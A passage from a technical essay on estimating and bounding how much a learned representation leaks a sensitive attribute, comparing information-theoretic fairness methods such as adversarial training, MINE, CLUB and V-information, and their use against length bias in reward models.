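The widely used ReLU function outputs 0 for every negative sum and leaves positive sums unchanged, so it can merge inputs. On the toy form, a neuron that computes max(0, 10Y + S − 3) outputs 0 for all defaulters and 7 or 8 for repayers. A second neuron that subtracts this result from 0.5 and applies ReLU again outputs 0.5 for every defaulter and 0 for every repayer. Its output therefore depends only on Y, and the leakage is 0.119 bits. Both remain true after small changes to any of the weights.

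Cerrato and colleagues acknowledge that ReLU networks thus escape the theorem. But the leakage is still piecewise constant, so its gradient doesn't guide the optimiser towards such weights. When the researchers trained a ReLU version of an adversarial method, probes could predict S about equally well at every penalty weight.

Computers also merge inputs by rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, a sigmoid neuron returns exactly 1 whenever its summed input exceeds about 17. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, measured how much information networks lose this way. They rounded each neuron's output to a fixed number of levels during training, which let them compute the information exactly. At 32 bits, almost no information was lost between layers. On handwritten digits, wide layers kept almost all of it even at 8 bits. A layer of two neurons did lose information, but networks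 with such a layer were only about 90% accurate, compared with over 95% for wider networks.

A layer of d neurons with k bits each has 2^(kd) possible states, so ten 8-bit neurons have 2⁸⁰, more than enough to give each row of any dataset its own state. Coarse rounding also doesn't selectively remove information about S. A layer with a single 1-bit neuron keeps at most 1 bit about X, but that bit could be the applicant's sex.

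### Estimates that depend on the bins

Researchers often divide each neuron's output in a deterministic network into bins and compute the information from the bin numbers, which gives a finite value that can change during training. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, used 30 equal bins between −1 and 1 on a small tanh network with 4,096 equally likely inputs. Their estimate of I(Z;X) rose early in training and then slowly fell, and they interpreted the fall as the network discarding irrelevant information.

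Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the fall in estimated mutual information with tanh but found none in ReLU layers. They explained the difference with a single neuron. As its weight grows, tanh pushes nearly all outputs close to −1 or 1, into the two outermost bins, and the estimate drops to about 1 bit. A ReLU neuron's output has no upper limit, so the estimate keeps rising.

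Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the calculation for the tanh network with smaller and smaller bins. The smallest bins gave an estimate of about 12 bits for every hidden layer at almost every point in training. That is the full entropy of 4,096 equally likely inputs, so the network had discarded no information about them. They concluded that the binned estimate measures how tightly the representations cluster. Lorenzen and colleagues found that estimates using 30 bins on a ReLU network violated the data processing inequality, with some later layers appearing to contain more information about the target than earlier ones. In *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025), the standard measure still depends on the activation function, showing compression only for tanh.

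Binned estimates of leakage have the same weakness. Let Z = Y + 0.001 S on the toy form. The estimated leakage is 0.119 bits with bins 0.1 wide, centred on 0 and 1, but 1 bit with bins 0.0001 wide. Both figures are correct for the binned values, but a vendor who receives the unrounded Z can determine every applicant's sex.

Saxe and colleagues object that the choice of bins is arbitrary because the network itself doesn't use them. This objection is decisive for privacy, but the lender can fix the problem by rounding Z or adding noise to it before passing it on. The calculation then describes what the vendor receives, and the data processing inequality covers anything the vendor does next.

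### Adding noise

Suppose the lender adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to Y + wS. The leakage now varies smoothly with w. It is 0.119 bits at w = 0, 0.120 bits at w = 0.01 and close to 1 bit at w = 0.5, so an optimiser can reduce it by shrinking w. The retained information is also finite, and β becomes a meaningful limit.

The noise only works if the encoder's outputs have a fixed range. Otherwise, the encoder could make the same noise negligible by multiplying its outputs by 1,000.

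Goldfeld and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron, both in training and in use, and counted errors on handwritten digits.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Errors |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 51 |
| 0.2 | 86 |
| 0.5 | 2,200 |

Moderate noise therefore reduces accuracy only a little, but it doesn't hide S unless training also penalises leakage. A neuron with outputs between −1 and 1 can output −1 for one group and 1 for the other. At a noise level of 0.1, these outputs are ten standard deviations from zero. Even at 0.5, which ruined the digit classifier, a vendor could guess S correctly 98% of the time from this one neuron.

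Adding noise makes I(Z;X) meaningful, but it is still hard to measure. Goldfeld and colleagues built an estimator for noisy networks, but the number of samples that any good estimator needs grows exponentially with the width of the layer. According to the theory, one of their experiments needed 4 billion samples to get within about 1.2 bits, an error larger than the 1 bit that a yes-or-no attribute can hold at most. They used 4 million samples after checking that more made no difference.

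The noise also has to cover every path from X to Z. *FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) trains two small add-ons to a frozen image model, one to capture the target and one to capture S. It limits the length of the S vector, adds Gaussian noise to it in training and in use, and joins it to the noise-free target vector. The combined representation leaks at least as much about S as the target vector alone, so if that vector is a one-to-one function of X, noise on the S vector removes no information about S. The method also uses penalties to push S out of the target vector. The paper reports that attackers predict S less accurately from the result, but the accuracy of those attackers does not measure I(Z;S).

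Releasing the encoding repeatedly weakens the protection. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 with probability 0.51 for one group and 0.49 for the other. One output leaks 0.0003 bits about the group. But a vendor who gets the same applicant encoded 10,000 times, with fresh randomness each time, can average the outputs and guess the group correctly 98% of the time.

### A layer of random binary neurons

Cerrato and colleagues' 2022 method combines randomness with quantisation. Each neuron i in one layer applies a sigmoid to its weighted sum to get a probability θᵢ, then outputs 1 with that probability and 0 otherwise. The other layers can be ordinary, and this mixture worked best in their experiments.

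Each neuron's leakage is easy to compute. Let qᵢ be the average of θᵢ over everyone and qᵢ(s) its average over the group with S = s. Then

I(Zᵢ;S) = h(qᵢ) − Σ p(s) h(qᵢ(s)),

where h is the binary entropy. With two equal groups, a neuron that fires for 60% of one and 40% of the other leaks 0.029 bits. The calculation needs only one average per group, and it varies smoothly with the weights because θᵢ does. The training loss is

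γ Σ I(Zᵢ;S) + (1 − γ) × (classification loss),

with γ between 0 and 1. It has no separate term for information about X, so the classification loss alone keeps Z from becoming constant.

A second variant measures the leakage of the whole layer by counting how often each pattern of zeros and ones occurs in each group. This is correct given enough data, but m neurons can produce 2^m patterns. The best version for the 1994 census data had layers of 50 neurons, which can produce about 10¹⁵ patterns, and trained on batches of 228 people. If the counts come from single batches and the network uses many patterns, nearly everyone has a unique pattern, and the estimate is close to H(S) regardless of the true leakage.

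Cerrato and colleagues tested both variants on images of digits with coloured backgrounds. In training, each digit had its own colour with probability 0.99 or 0.995, while in the test images the colours were random. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly. The results for the plain network and for RUBi, a competing method for removing bias, come from earlier work.

| | Bias 0.99 | Bias 0.995 |
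|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 89.1 | 72.1 |
| RUBi | 93.6 | 90.4 |
| Counting variant | 88.54 | 89.08 |
| Per-neuron penalty | 96.02 | 90.64 |

The per-neuron penalty clearly helped, but probably not by achieving independence. At a bias of 0.995, colour almost determines the digit in the training images, and H(Y|S) is only about 0.06 bits out of 3.32. If Z were independent of colour there, it could carry at most those 0.06 bits about the digit, since

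I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;S) + I(Z;Y|S) ≤ 0 + H(Y|S).

An encoder that recognises the shapes perfectly leaks about 3.26 bits of information about colour on the training images and none on the test images. A penalty strong enough to enforce the criterion in training would have ruled out this encoder.

They also examined how well γ controls the result on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending by people previously arrested in the US, with ethnicity as S. Their fairness measure compares the chance that the model ranks a reoffender from one group above a non-reoffender from the other with the same chance when the groups are swapped. The correlation between γ and fairness was 0.924 for the per-neuron penalty and 0.781 for the counting variant. It was −0.168 for an older method based on a variational autoencoder, and an adversarial method showed little correlation.

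This makes γ a much more predictable setting than in the older methods, but the measure covers ranking errors, not leakage. When Cerrato and colleagues trained a random forest to predict S from the representations, the per-neuron method did well on the census and bank data but hid ethnicity comparatively poorly on COMPAS, the dataset with the high correlation.

### The flaw in the per-neuron penalty

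The method relies on a false lemma, which states that the neurons' separate leakages add up to at least the leakage of the whole layer. If this were true, reducing the sum to zero would make Z independent of S. For a counterexample, let S be a fair bit and N an independent fair coin flip, and suppose the layer has two neurons, which output N and S XOR N. Each output on its own is independent of S, so the sum is zero, but the two together determine S, so the layer leaks 1 bit.

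The proof uses total correlation, the amount by which the neurons' separate entropies exceed their joint entropy:

T(Z) = Σ H(Zᵢ) − H(Z).

With T(Z|S) for the same quantity given S, Cerrato and colleagues correctly derive

Σ I(Zᵢ;S) − I(Z;S) = T(Z) − T(Z|S).

They then assert, incorrectly, that the right side can't be negative. Both terms are nonnegative, but their difference can be negative. If Z consists of N and S XOR N, then T(Z) = 2 − 2 = 0 and T(Z|S) = 2 − 1 = 1, so the difference is −1.

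The lemma holds exactly when T(Z) is at least T(Z|S). This is the case, for example, when the neurons are independent of one another within each group, since T(Z|S) is then zero. Each neuron in this layer is randomised separately, but that only makes the neurons independent given X. They can still depend on one another within a group, because if N is a column on the form, an earlier layer can compute S XOR N and pass it on. Even if each of the two neurons gives the wrong output 10% of the time, the sum is zero and the layer still leaks 0.32 bits.

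The loss can even reward this kind of encoding. Suppose the toy lender's form also includes a fair coin flip N, unrelated to S and Y. One neuron outputs N and another outputs Y XOR N. Each is independent of S on its own, so the penalty is zero. The later layers can combine them to recover Y perfectly, so the classification loss is also zero. No encoder can score better at any γ, yet Z still leaks 0.119 bits about S and allows a parity gap of 40 points. The experiments don't establish that training found such encodings. The weak result on COMPAS would be consistent with them, but a penalty that was too small would explain it equally well.

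The same layer does allow a valid bound. Because the neurons are independent given X, H(Z|X) is the sum of the separate terms H(Zᵢ|X), while H(Z) is at most the sum of the H(Zᵢ). Therefore

I(Z;S) ≤ I(Z;X) ≤ Σ I(Zᵢ;X),

and each term on the right is h(qᵢ) minus the average of h(θᵢ), which a program can compute as easily as the original penalty. The drawback is that this penalty charges for all information about X, including what Z needs to predict Y.

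## Estimating and bounding leakage during training

Since a training program can only estimate I(Z;S), the direction of the error matters. Suppose the lender minimises a quantity that is never below the leakage. Once that quantity reaches 0.01 bits, the leakage is at most 0.01 bits. If the quantity is instead never above the leakage, reaching 0.01 bits does not limit the leakage, which could still be a full bit. Minimising leakage therefore requires an upper bound, but the most common training method uses a lower bound.

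### Why an adversary gives a lower bound

An adversary reads Z and gives each value of S a probability r(s|z). Its loss is the average of log₂ (1/r(s|z)), which splits into two parts:

loss = H(S|Z) + D(r).

Here D(r) is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the true p(s|z) from the adversary's r(s|z). Leakage is H(S) − H(S|Z), so

H(S) − loss = I(Z;S) − D(r) ≤ I(Z;S).

The best possible adversary has D(r) = 0 and measures the leakage exactly. Every other adversary underestimates it, sometimes as zero. In the earlier example, Z is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and S = 1 exactly when Z = 0. An adversary that applies logistic regression to Z does best by predicting S = 1 with probability one third for every Z. Its loss is then 0.918 bits, which equals H(S), so its leakage estimate is zero even though Z completely determines S.

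Song and colleagues add a correction for this shortfall. If D(r) is at most ℓ, then

I(Z;S) ≤ H(S) − loss + ℓ.

This is a true upper bound, but computing ℓ requires knowing how far the adversary is from p(s|z), which is what the adversary was supposed to find. In the example, ℓ is 0.918 bits. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their adversarial estimate is a guaranteed bound only if the adversary is optimal.

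Training makes the problem worse because the encoder can lower the estimate, and therefore its loss, equally well by leaking less or by making D(r) larger. Moyer and colleagues found that the adversary trained alongside one such encoder predicted S badly, while a new adversary trained afterwards predicted it easily. Gupta and colleagues took deterministic representations from two adversarial methods and found that just rescaling the entries of Z to a standard mean and spread made S very easy to predict, even for a model no more complex than the original adversary.

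### MINE, another lower bound

MINE, the mutual information neural estimator that Belghazi and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces the adversary with a network that gives each pair (z, s) a score T(z,s). In bits, its estimate is the largest value it can find of

average of T(z,s) − log₂ (average of 2^T(z,s′)).

The first average is over real pairs (z, s). For the second, the program shuffles S among the people in the batch, so that s′ is independent of z. The expression never exceeds the leakage, and it equals the leakage when T is log₂ [p(z,s) / (p(z) p(s))].

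In *Learning Unbiased Representations via Mutual Information Backpropagation*, Ragonesi, Volpi and colleagues (2020) add this mutual information estimate to the training loss as a penalty. They argue that the method isn't adversarial, because the estimator measures the information and doesn't compete with the encoder. They can therefore train the estimator to convergence at every step, whereas a fully trained adversary would leave the encoder with gradients close to zero.

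The distinction doesn't hold up well. The encoder still minimises what another network maximises, and what it minimises is still a lower bound. When S has a few known values, one can also turn any score T into an adversary:

r(s|z) = p(s) 2^T(z,s) / n(z), where n(z) = Σ p(s) 2^T(z,s).

This adversary's estimate of the leakage is the average of T minus the average of log₂ n(z). MINE's estimate is the average of T minus log₂ of the average of n(z). The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so the adversary's estimate is at least as high as MINE's, and therefore at least as close to the true leakage. For a binary S, MINE is an adversary that uses a slightly worse estimate of the leakage.

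The argument about gradients has a similar weakness. Moyer and colleagues advise the opposite, training the adversary more, because this brings its gradient closer to the ideal adversary's. Under the logarithmic loss, a fully trained adversary and a fully trained MINE both measure I(Z;S), so they give the encoder the same gradient. If that gradient is zero, as it often is for a deterministic encoder, adding noise helps with either method.

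Ragonesi and colleagues also use the estimate to choose between trained models, preferring the lowest value among models that fit the data well. They report that such models generalise better to data without the bias. This selection rule is useful when the validation data share the training data's bias, but it also favours models whose leakage the estimator missed.

### An upper bound from a decoder

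A network's loss is never smaller than the entropy it approximates. The adversary approximates H(S|Z), which enters the leakage with a minus sign, so its errors make the estimate too low. Moyer and colleagues looked for an expression in which the approximated entropy has a plus sign. They start from the identity I(Z;S) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;X|S), which holds because the encoder sees only X, and expand the last term:

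I(Z;S) = I(Z;X) − H(X|S) + H(X|Z,S).

A decoder that receives both Z and S and gives each input x a probability q(x|z,s) has an average loss of at least H(X|Z,S). Therefore

I(Z;S) ≤ I(Z;X) − H(X|S) + decoder loss.

H(X|S) depends only on the data, so it does not affect training. The remaining terms form the compression problem described earlier, with a decoder that already knows S. On the toy form, the three-value encoder has I(Z;X) = 0.881 bits, and H(X|S) is also 0.881 bits. A perfect decoder recovers X from Z and S with no loss, so the bound and the leakage are both exactly zero.

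Moyer and colleagues compared their method with a variational method by Louizos and colleagues and an adversarial one by Xie and colleagues. They trained new adversaries on the finished representations. The table gives the percentage of people for whom a predictor got S or Y right. S is sex in the Adult census data and an age group in the German credit data.

| | Adult, S | Adult, Y | German, S | German, Y |
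|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the larger class | 67.5 | 75.2 | 72.5 | 69.5 |
| Louizos and colleagues | 88.2 | 84.2 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| Xie and colleagues | 88.8 | 83.1 | 81.1 | 69.5 |
| Moyer and colleagues | 77.6 | 84.2 | 69.8 | 71.0 |

On Adult, their method hid sex much better than the other two methods against all four adversaries, from logistic regression to a network with three hidden layers, without reducing task accuracy. But 77.6% accuracy in predicting sex is still well above the 67.5% achievable by guessing, and it implies a leakage of at least h(0.675) − h(0.776) = 0.14 bits. The same calculation gives at least 0.39 and 0.40 bits for the other two methods. Minimising an upper bound therefore reduced the leakage a lot but left much more than most uses could tolerate.

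The results on the German dataset show little. An adversary that is right 69.8% of the time does worse than one that always guesses the larger group, so this accuracy reflects a poor adversary rather than unusually good hiding of the group. The dataset has only 1,000 people, and even a test on all of them would have a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. A conference reviewer of the paper by Moyer and colleagues also named this dataset as an example of results that were not fully convincing.

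### What makes the decoder bound loose

The bound exceeds the leakage by the amount the decoder falls short of the best possible decoder. This gap may be a fraction of a bit for a short form. For a scan of 100,000 pixels, a decoder that falls short by a thousandth of a bit per pixel adds 100 bits to the bound, even though a yes-or-no S can leak at most 1 bit.

The compression term adds more slack. I(Z;X) compares the distribution of Z for one input with its distribution over all inputs, which is hard to compute. Moyer and colleagues instead compare the encodings of pairs of inputs, which has a simple formula when the encoder adds Gaussian noise. The average over pairs is never below I(Z;X) but can be far above it. Suppose two equally likely inputs have encodings centred on 0 and 1, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. Z then holds almost exactly 1 bit about X, but the pairwise average is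 36 bits. Another reviewer called the reliance on Gaussian encoders the paper's biggest drawback.

H(X|S), like H(X), is unknown for real data, so the bound can serve as a penalty but not as a hard limit.

### A simpler bound that also limits what Z keeps

Song and colleagues' other bound needs neither a decoder nor H(X|S). Z can't tell more about S than about X and S together, so

I(Z;S) ≤ I(Z;X,S) ≤ average divergence of p(z|x,s) from m(z),

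where m is any fixed distribution, such as a standard normal one. A program can compute the right side directly, and the result is a guaranteed upper bound in bits, apart from sampling error.

The drawback is that a cap on I(Z;X,S) also caps the information Z keeps beyond S, since I(Z;X,S) = I(Z;S) + I(Z;X|S) by the chain rule. If the lender sets the cap at 0.01 bits, Z can keep at most 0.01 bits about anything. Song and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend the bound to users who care more about guarantees than about useful representations. When they allowed a useful Z on the Adult data, the bound was 9.95, while their estimate of the leakage was 0.08. Sex can't leak more than 1 bit, so a bound of 9.95 doesn't restrict how much of it leaks.

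### How Gupta and colleagues' weights lose the guarantee

Gupta and colleagues return to the difference I(Z;X) − I(Z;X|S). They bound the first term from above with a fixed normal distribution, as Song and colleagues do, and the second from below without a decoder. A scoring function receives a person's X, that person's Z, and the Zs of others in the same group, and learns to give the right Z a high score. The better it does this, the more information Z must hold about X beyond S. The standard form of this estimate can't exceed log₂ M bits, where M is the number of candidates, including the right one. With 64 candidates the limit is 6 bits, so for a Z that keeps 10 bits about X and leaks nothing, the bound on leakage is still at least 4 bits.

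With equal weights, an upper bound minus a lower bound is an upper bound on the leakage. But Gupta and colleagues found that the method worked better when they counted the second term twice, and they made this their default. The identity shows what they then penalise:

I(Z;X) − 2 I(Z;X|S) = I(Z;S) − I(Z;X|S).

This is the leakage minus the information that Z keeps beyond S, so it can be much lower than the leakage. On the toy form, passing on everything scores 0.119 bits and leaks 1 bit. A constant scores 0 and leaks nothing, but Z = Y gets a better score, −0.762, while leaking 0.119 bits. Training then minimizes a quantity that is no longer an upper bound on leakage, so the theorem linking leakage to parity can't turn it into a limit on the parity gap. The lender could restore the guarantee by recomputing the bound with equal weights after training, if it turned out small enough to be useful.

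Gupta and colleagues scored each method by how much of the plot of parity against accuracy it covered, with a maximum of 1. On Adult, their method, which used unequal weights, scored 0.307, compared with 0.251 for Song and colleagues' method and 0.182 for a version of Moyer and colleagues'. Three purely adversarial methods scored between 0.087 and 0.155. These scores come from particular classifiers trained on Z, so they show a good trade-off in practice but do not establish the guarantee in the paper's title.

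### CLUB and the condition it needs

Cheng and colleagues proposed CLUB, the contrastive log-ratio upper bound, in 2020. It uses a classifier q(s|z), trained in the same way as an adversary, but scores it differently:

CLUB = average of log₂ q(s|z) over real pairs − average of log₂ q(s|z) over shuffled pairs.

If q is exactly right, this is an upper bound. For an imperfect q, adding and subtracting the average of log₂ p(s) gives

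CLUB = I(Z;S) + D(independent, q) − D(true, q).

D(true, q) is the average divergence of the true p(s|z) from q(s|z), and D(independent, q) is the average divergence of the overall p(s) from q(s|z). CLUB is an upper bound exactly when D(independent, q) is at least as large as D(true, q), meaning that q is at least as close to the true relation between Z and S as to independence. If the classifier q ignores Z, CLUB is 0 however much information Z leaks about S.

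In the toy lender example with Z = Y, Z leaks 0.119 bits about S and matches S for 70% of applicants. The table shows the CLUB estimate for classifiers that assign different probabilities to a match.

| Probability of a match according to q | CLUB |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 55% | 0.058 bits |
| 60.1% | 0.119 bits |
| 70% (correct) | 0.244 bits |

CLUB is twice the leakage when the classifier is correct. If the classifier is only half-trained and assigns 55% probability to a match, CLUB is half the leakage, only slightly above the 0.051 bits that an ordinary adversary with the same probabilities would give. CLUB can even be negative. If the encoder switches to an output that is always the opposite of S while the classifier still assigns 70% probability to a match, CLUB falls to −0.61 bits while the leakage rises to a full bit. Retraining the classifier would correct this, so CLUB, like adversarial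 training, depends on the classifier keeping up with the encoder.

### Reward models and the length of answers

CLUB has a recent use in training reward models, which score a language model's answers. Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers that people have compared. It often learns to give long answers higher scores, and the language model trained on those scores then becomes wordy. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) treats length as a sensitive attribute. S is whether the preferred answer is the longer of the two, and Z is the difference between the reward model's internal representations of the two answers. The training loss adds CLUB to the usual loss for predicting which answer people preferred.

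They fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters. The small classifier inside CLUB had a learning rate 500 times that of the reward model, which should help it keep up. On a standard test set, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward fell only from 0.533 to 0.468, though this was the lowest correlation among the methods they compared. If length and reward were jointly normal, their mutual information would have fallen from 0.24 to 0.18 bits.

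The correlation could remain even if the penalty worked. The penalty covers only which of two answers to the same question is longer, while the correlation is measured across questions, and the good answers to hard questions may all be long. Some long answers also deserve their higher scores. But Li and colleagues present CLUB as an upper bound without stating the condition the classifier must meet, and whether it met that condition can't be determined from a correlation.

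A language model trained on the new rewards wrote answers averaging 679 tokens (words or parts of words), against 754 for the baseline, and its average score on nine benchmarks was 66.2, against 62.8. The method also reduced formatting bias. After training on data with false preferences for bold text, an ordinary reward model preferred the bold version of an answer 89% of the time, while one trained with the new method did so 51.2% of the time. An earlier method designed for formatting reached 50.5%. Deleting the biased examples gave 49% but made the reward model worse at other judgements.

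*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) uses correlation instead of mutual information. It trains a second model to predict the reward from the length and penalises the correlation between the reward and that prediction, alternating between training this model and the reward model every eight steps. Because the second model can fit a curve, the method can catch relationships that a plain correlation with length would miss. It still misses any dependence that leaves the average reward the same at every length, such as long answers having more variable scores.

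Other researchers have tried to avoid training an estimator. In *A Novel Information-Theoretic Objective to Disentangle Representations for Fair Classification*, Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2023) argued that adversaries, MINE and CLUB all add a second training loop that is slow and needs careful tuning. Their penalty pulls together the representations of people with the same Y and different S, and pushes apart those of people with different Y. It aims at equalized odds, I(Z;S|Y) = 0, instead of independence. Their supporting theorem gives a lower bound on the information shared by the two groups' representations, so it does not bound the conditional leakage from above.

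### Large values can't be certified, and small ones are hard to detect

According to *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026), McAllester and Stratos proved that no method that works for every distribution can use N samples to certify, with high confidence, a mutual information above the order of log N.

Suppose, for example, that Z is a copy of X, and the lender sees 1,000 forms that are all different. They might come from an unlimited variety of forms, or from only a million equally likely ones. With a million, a sample of 1,000 would still have no repeats about 61% of the time, and I(Z;X) would be only about 20 bits. So no reliable method can use this sample to guarantee that I(Z;X) is much more than 20 bits.

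The limit doesn't apply directly to leakage about a yes-or-no S, which never exceeds 1 bit, but it matters for upper bounds that subtract retained information. If Z keeps 50 bits about X and the data are enough to certify only 20 of them, the certified bound on leakage is 30 bits, even if the true leakage is zero.

The leakage itself is hard to estimate because a small value is difficult to tell from zero. Suppose the lender tests one decision on 1,000 applicants, half from each group, with about half approved. The difference between the approval rates has a standard error of 3.2 points, so a true gap of 6 points, which needs only 0.0026 bits of leakage, is barely distinguishable from none. To detect a gap of 1 point equally well, the lender would need 40,000 applicants, even if it already knew which decision to test. An estimator also has to find the most revealing decision.

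### Why counting finds leakage that isn't there

When Z has a limited number of possible values, one can estimate the leakage by counting how many people from each group have each value. This avoids relying on an adversary network, which can underestimate the leakage, but the estimate is biased upward. Suppose Z sorts 1,000 people into 100 cells of about ten, the two groups are equally large, and Z is independent of S, so the true leakage is zero. Most cells will still not split exactly five to five, and every uneven split raises the estimate.

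In a cell with n people, the share with S = 1 has a variance of 1/(4n). Near one half, the entropy of a share p is lower than 1 bit by about (2/ln 2)(p − ½)², which averages 0.72/n. With ten people per cell this is 0.072 bits. The same effect lowers the estimate of H(S) by 0.0007 bits, so the estimated leakage is about 0.07 bits when the truth is zero. (An exact calculation gives nearly 0.08.) In general the bias is approximately

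(cells − 1) × (values of S − 1) / (2 N ln 2).

A leakage of 0.07 bits would allow a parity gap of 31 points, so the lender might reject an independent representation. If it required an estimate below 0.01 bits, only encoders with at most 14 cells would pass on average, and training would push the encoder to merge cells whether or not they revealed anything. The lender would need data from about a million people to bring the bias for 100 cells below 0.00007 bits, the level that guarantees a gap of at most 1 point.

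The bias is a form of overfitting. The table of counts is in effect an adversary with one adjustable probability per cell, and the lender is scoring it on the same people it was fitted to. On new people, the splits that arose by chance would be wrong, and the estimate would come out slightly below zero. The rule that an adversary gives a lower bound holds for averages over the population, so a lender should score any adversary on people it wasn't trained on.

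*FairEnc* (Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu, 2026) uses a count-based penalty in a model that detects glaucoma from eye images. It describes each image by its similarity to 64 learned reference vectors and estimates from batches of 32 images how much these similarities reveal about race, gender, ethnicity and language. If each image were assigned to only one of 64 equally common cells, the estimate for a balanced yes-or-no attribute would average 0.77 bits even with no leakage, because most images would be alone in their cells.

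Their method reduces this bias by spreading each image's weight over several cells, by an amount that depends on how distinct the similarities are. But the calculation measures the leakage of a cell drawn at random with those weights. Such a cell is a noisy version of Z, so by the data processing inequality its leakage is at most that of Z. The penalty can therefore be too high in a batch because of chance, and too low in the population because of the spreading.

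The penalty still seems to help training, even though its value in bits isn't a reliable measure of what leaks. In zero-shot tests, the parity gap by race fell from 9.7 points for the original model to 3.2 for the full method, although that method also includes adversaries and rewritten clinical notes. When Elhabebe and colleagues removed only the penalty, diagnostic accuracy was slightly higher and fairness was clearly worse.

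### What recent estimators can measure

*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) proposes a protocol for neural estimators that includes early stopping, confidence intervals and a check for bias. The check repeats the estimate on smaller subsets of the data and extrapolates to an infinite sample. In the example with 100 cells, the estimate from 500 people would be about twice the estimate from 1,000, as expected if it were all bias, and the extrapolated value would be roughly zero.

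According to the paper, success also requires data with a simple, low-dimensional underlying structure, a network flexible enough to represent that structure, and enough samples. These conditions are reasonable for data that nobody has tampered with. An encoder trained to defeat an estimator is a harder case, because it can lower the penalty by making the relation between Z and S more complicated.

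Foresti and colleagues compared several kinds of estimator in 2026 and found that none was best in every case. They built pairs of images that share a known amount of information, for instance by drawing both from the same class. The table shows the estimators' errors, converted to bits, when the true mutual information is zero and when it is the smallest positive value tried in these tests. MINDE uses diffusion models, the kind of network used in many image generators. KSG and WKL use distances between neighbouring data points, and InfoNCE is a contrastive estimate like the one Gupta and colleagues adapted. A dash means the method was too slow or numerically unstable.

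| | Photographs summarised in 16 numbers: truth 0 | truth 0.72 | Raw images of digits: truth 0 | truth 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | – |
| WKL | 0.00 | 0.72 | – | – |
| MINE | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| InfoNCE | 0.00 | 0.01 | – | – |
| MINDE, conditional version | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| MINDE, joint version | 5.9 | 5.9 | – | – |

The zeros are weak evidence of accuracy, because an estimator that fails to detect leakage can also return zero. On the photographs, WKL's error equals the true value at every level tested, as it would if WKL always returned zero. MINE also returns zero if its network has learned nothing, and on the raw digits its error was already half the true value at 0.72 bits. The conditional version of MINDE makes the opposite error, giving 0.09 or 0.10 bits when the true value is zero. A lender with a limit of 0.01 bits could not use it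 to confirm that an independent representation complies.

The smallest positive value in these tests is also 72 times that limit, so the tests don't show whether any of the methods would detect a leakage of 0.01 bits. Foresti and colleagues recommend compressing high-dimensional data before estimating, because even neural estimators did far better on the summarised photographs than on raw ones. But by the data processing inequality, even a perfect estimate made after compressing Z gives only a lower bound on the leakage from the original Z.

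## Testing what is left, and weaker criteria that can be enforced

After training, the lender can freeze the encoder and train a probe, a new predictor of S, on its outputs. If the probe predicts S better than guessing for people it wasn't trained on, Z contains information about S. If it doesn't, Z may still contain information about S that this kind of probe can't detect.

### Information relative to a class of predictors

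Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this into a definition. Choose a class V of predictors, such as all logistic regressions or all networks of a given size. Each predictor f in the class turns a value z into a probability f(s|z) for each s. Let H_V(S|Z) be the lowest average of log₂ (1/f(s|z)) that any predictor in V can achieve, and H_V(S) the lowest that one can achieve without seeing Z. The information that Z holds about S, relative to V, is

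I_V(Z→S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S|Z).

The class V must include predictors that ignore Z, so I_V is never negative, and it is zero when Z and S are independent. If V contains every possible predictor, I_V equals I(Z;S). If V is smaller but can still output the overall group shares, I_V is at most I(Z;S). A probe's score on new people is at most I_V, apart from sampling error. So a probe may fail because training missed the best predictor in its class, or because even the best one can't use the information.

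Xu and colleagues use encryption to show how far I_V can fall below I(Z;S). When Z contains each applicant's sex in encrypted form, as in the earlier example, I(Z;S) is 1 bit, but I_V is practically zero if V contains only predictors that run in a reasonable time. Every probe the lender tries will fail. If V also includes a function that decrypts with the private key, I_V rises to 1 bit.

Decryption also shows that I_V violates the data processing inequality, since processing Z can raise I_V. The same happens without cryptography. When Z is −1, 0 or 1 and S = 1 exactly when Z = 0, logistic regression learns nothing about S from Z but can get all 0.918 bits from |Z|. Xu and colleagues count this as an advantage, because feature learning is meant to make information easier to use. For the lender it is a serious loss, because a limit on I(Z;S) covers whatever vendors later compute from Z, while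 a limit on I_V covers a vendor only if its processing and final prediction together amount to a predictor in V.

In return, I_V is easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the error that depends on the sample size and on how flexible V is, but this limit is large compared with small values of I_V. With 10,000 people and predictions between 1% and 99%, the part of the limit that doesn't depend on V is alone 0.36 bits at 95% confidence. Reducing that part to 0.01 bits would take about 13 million people.

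### Attributes recovered after adversarial training

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a recurrent network on tweets to predict either the sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user. An adversary trained alongside it tried to predict the writer's race (inferred from dialect), gender or age. Each attribute had two groups of equal size, so guessing gives 50%. During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to around 50%. They then froze the encoder and trained a probe.

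| Task and attribute | Probe accuracy, no adversary in training | Probe accuracy, adversary in training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

With two equal groups, an accuracy of 63.1% means that a vendor could create a parity gap of 26 points.

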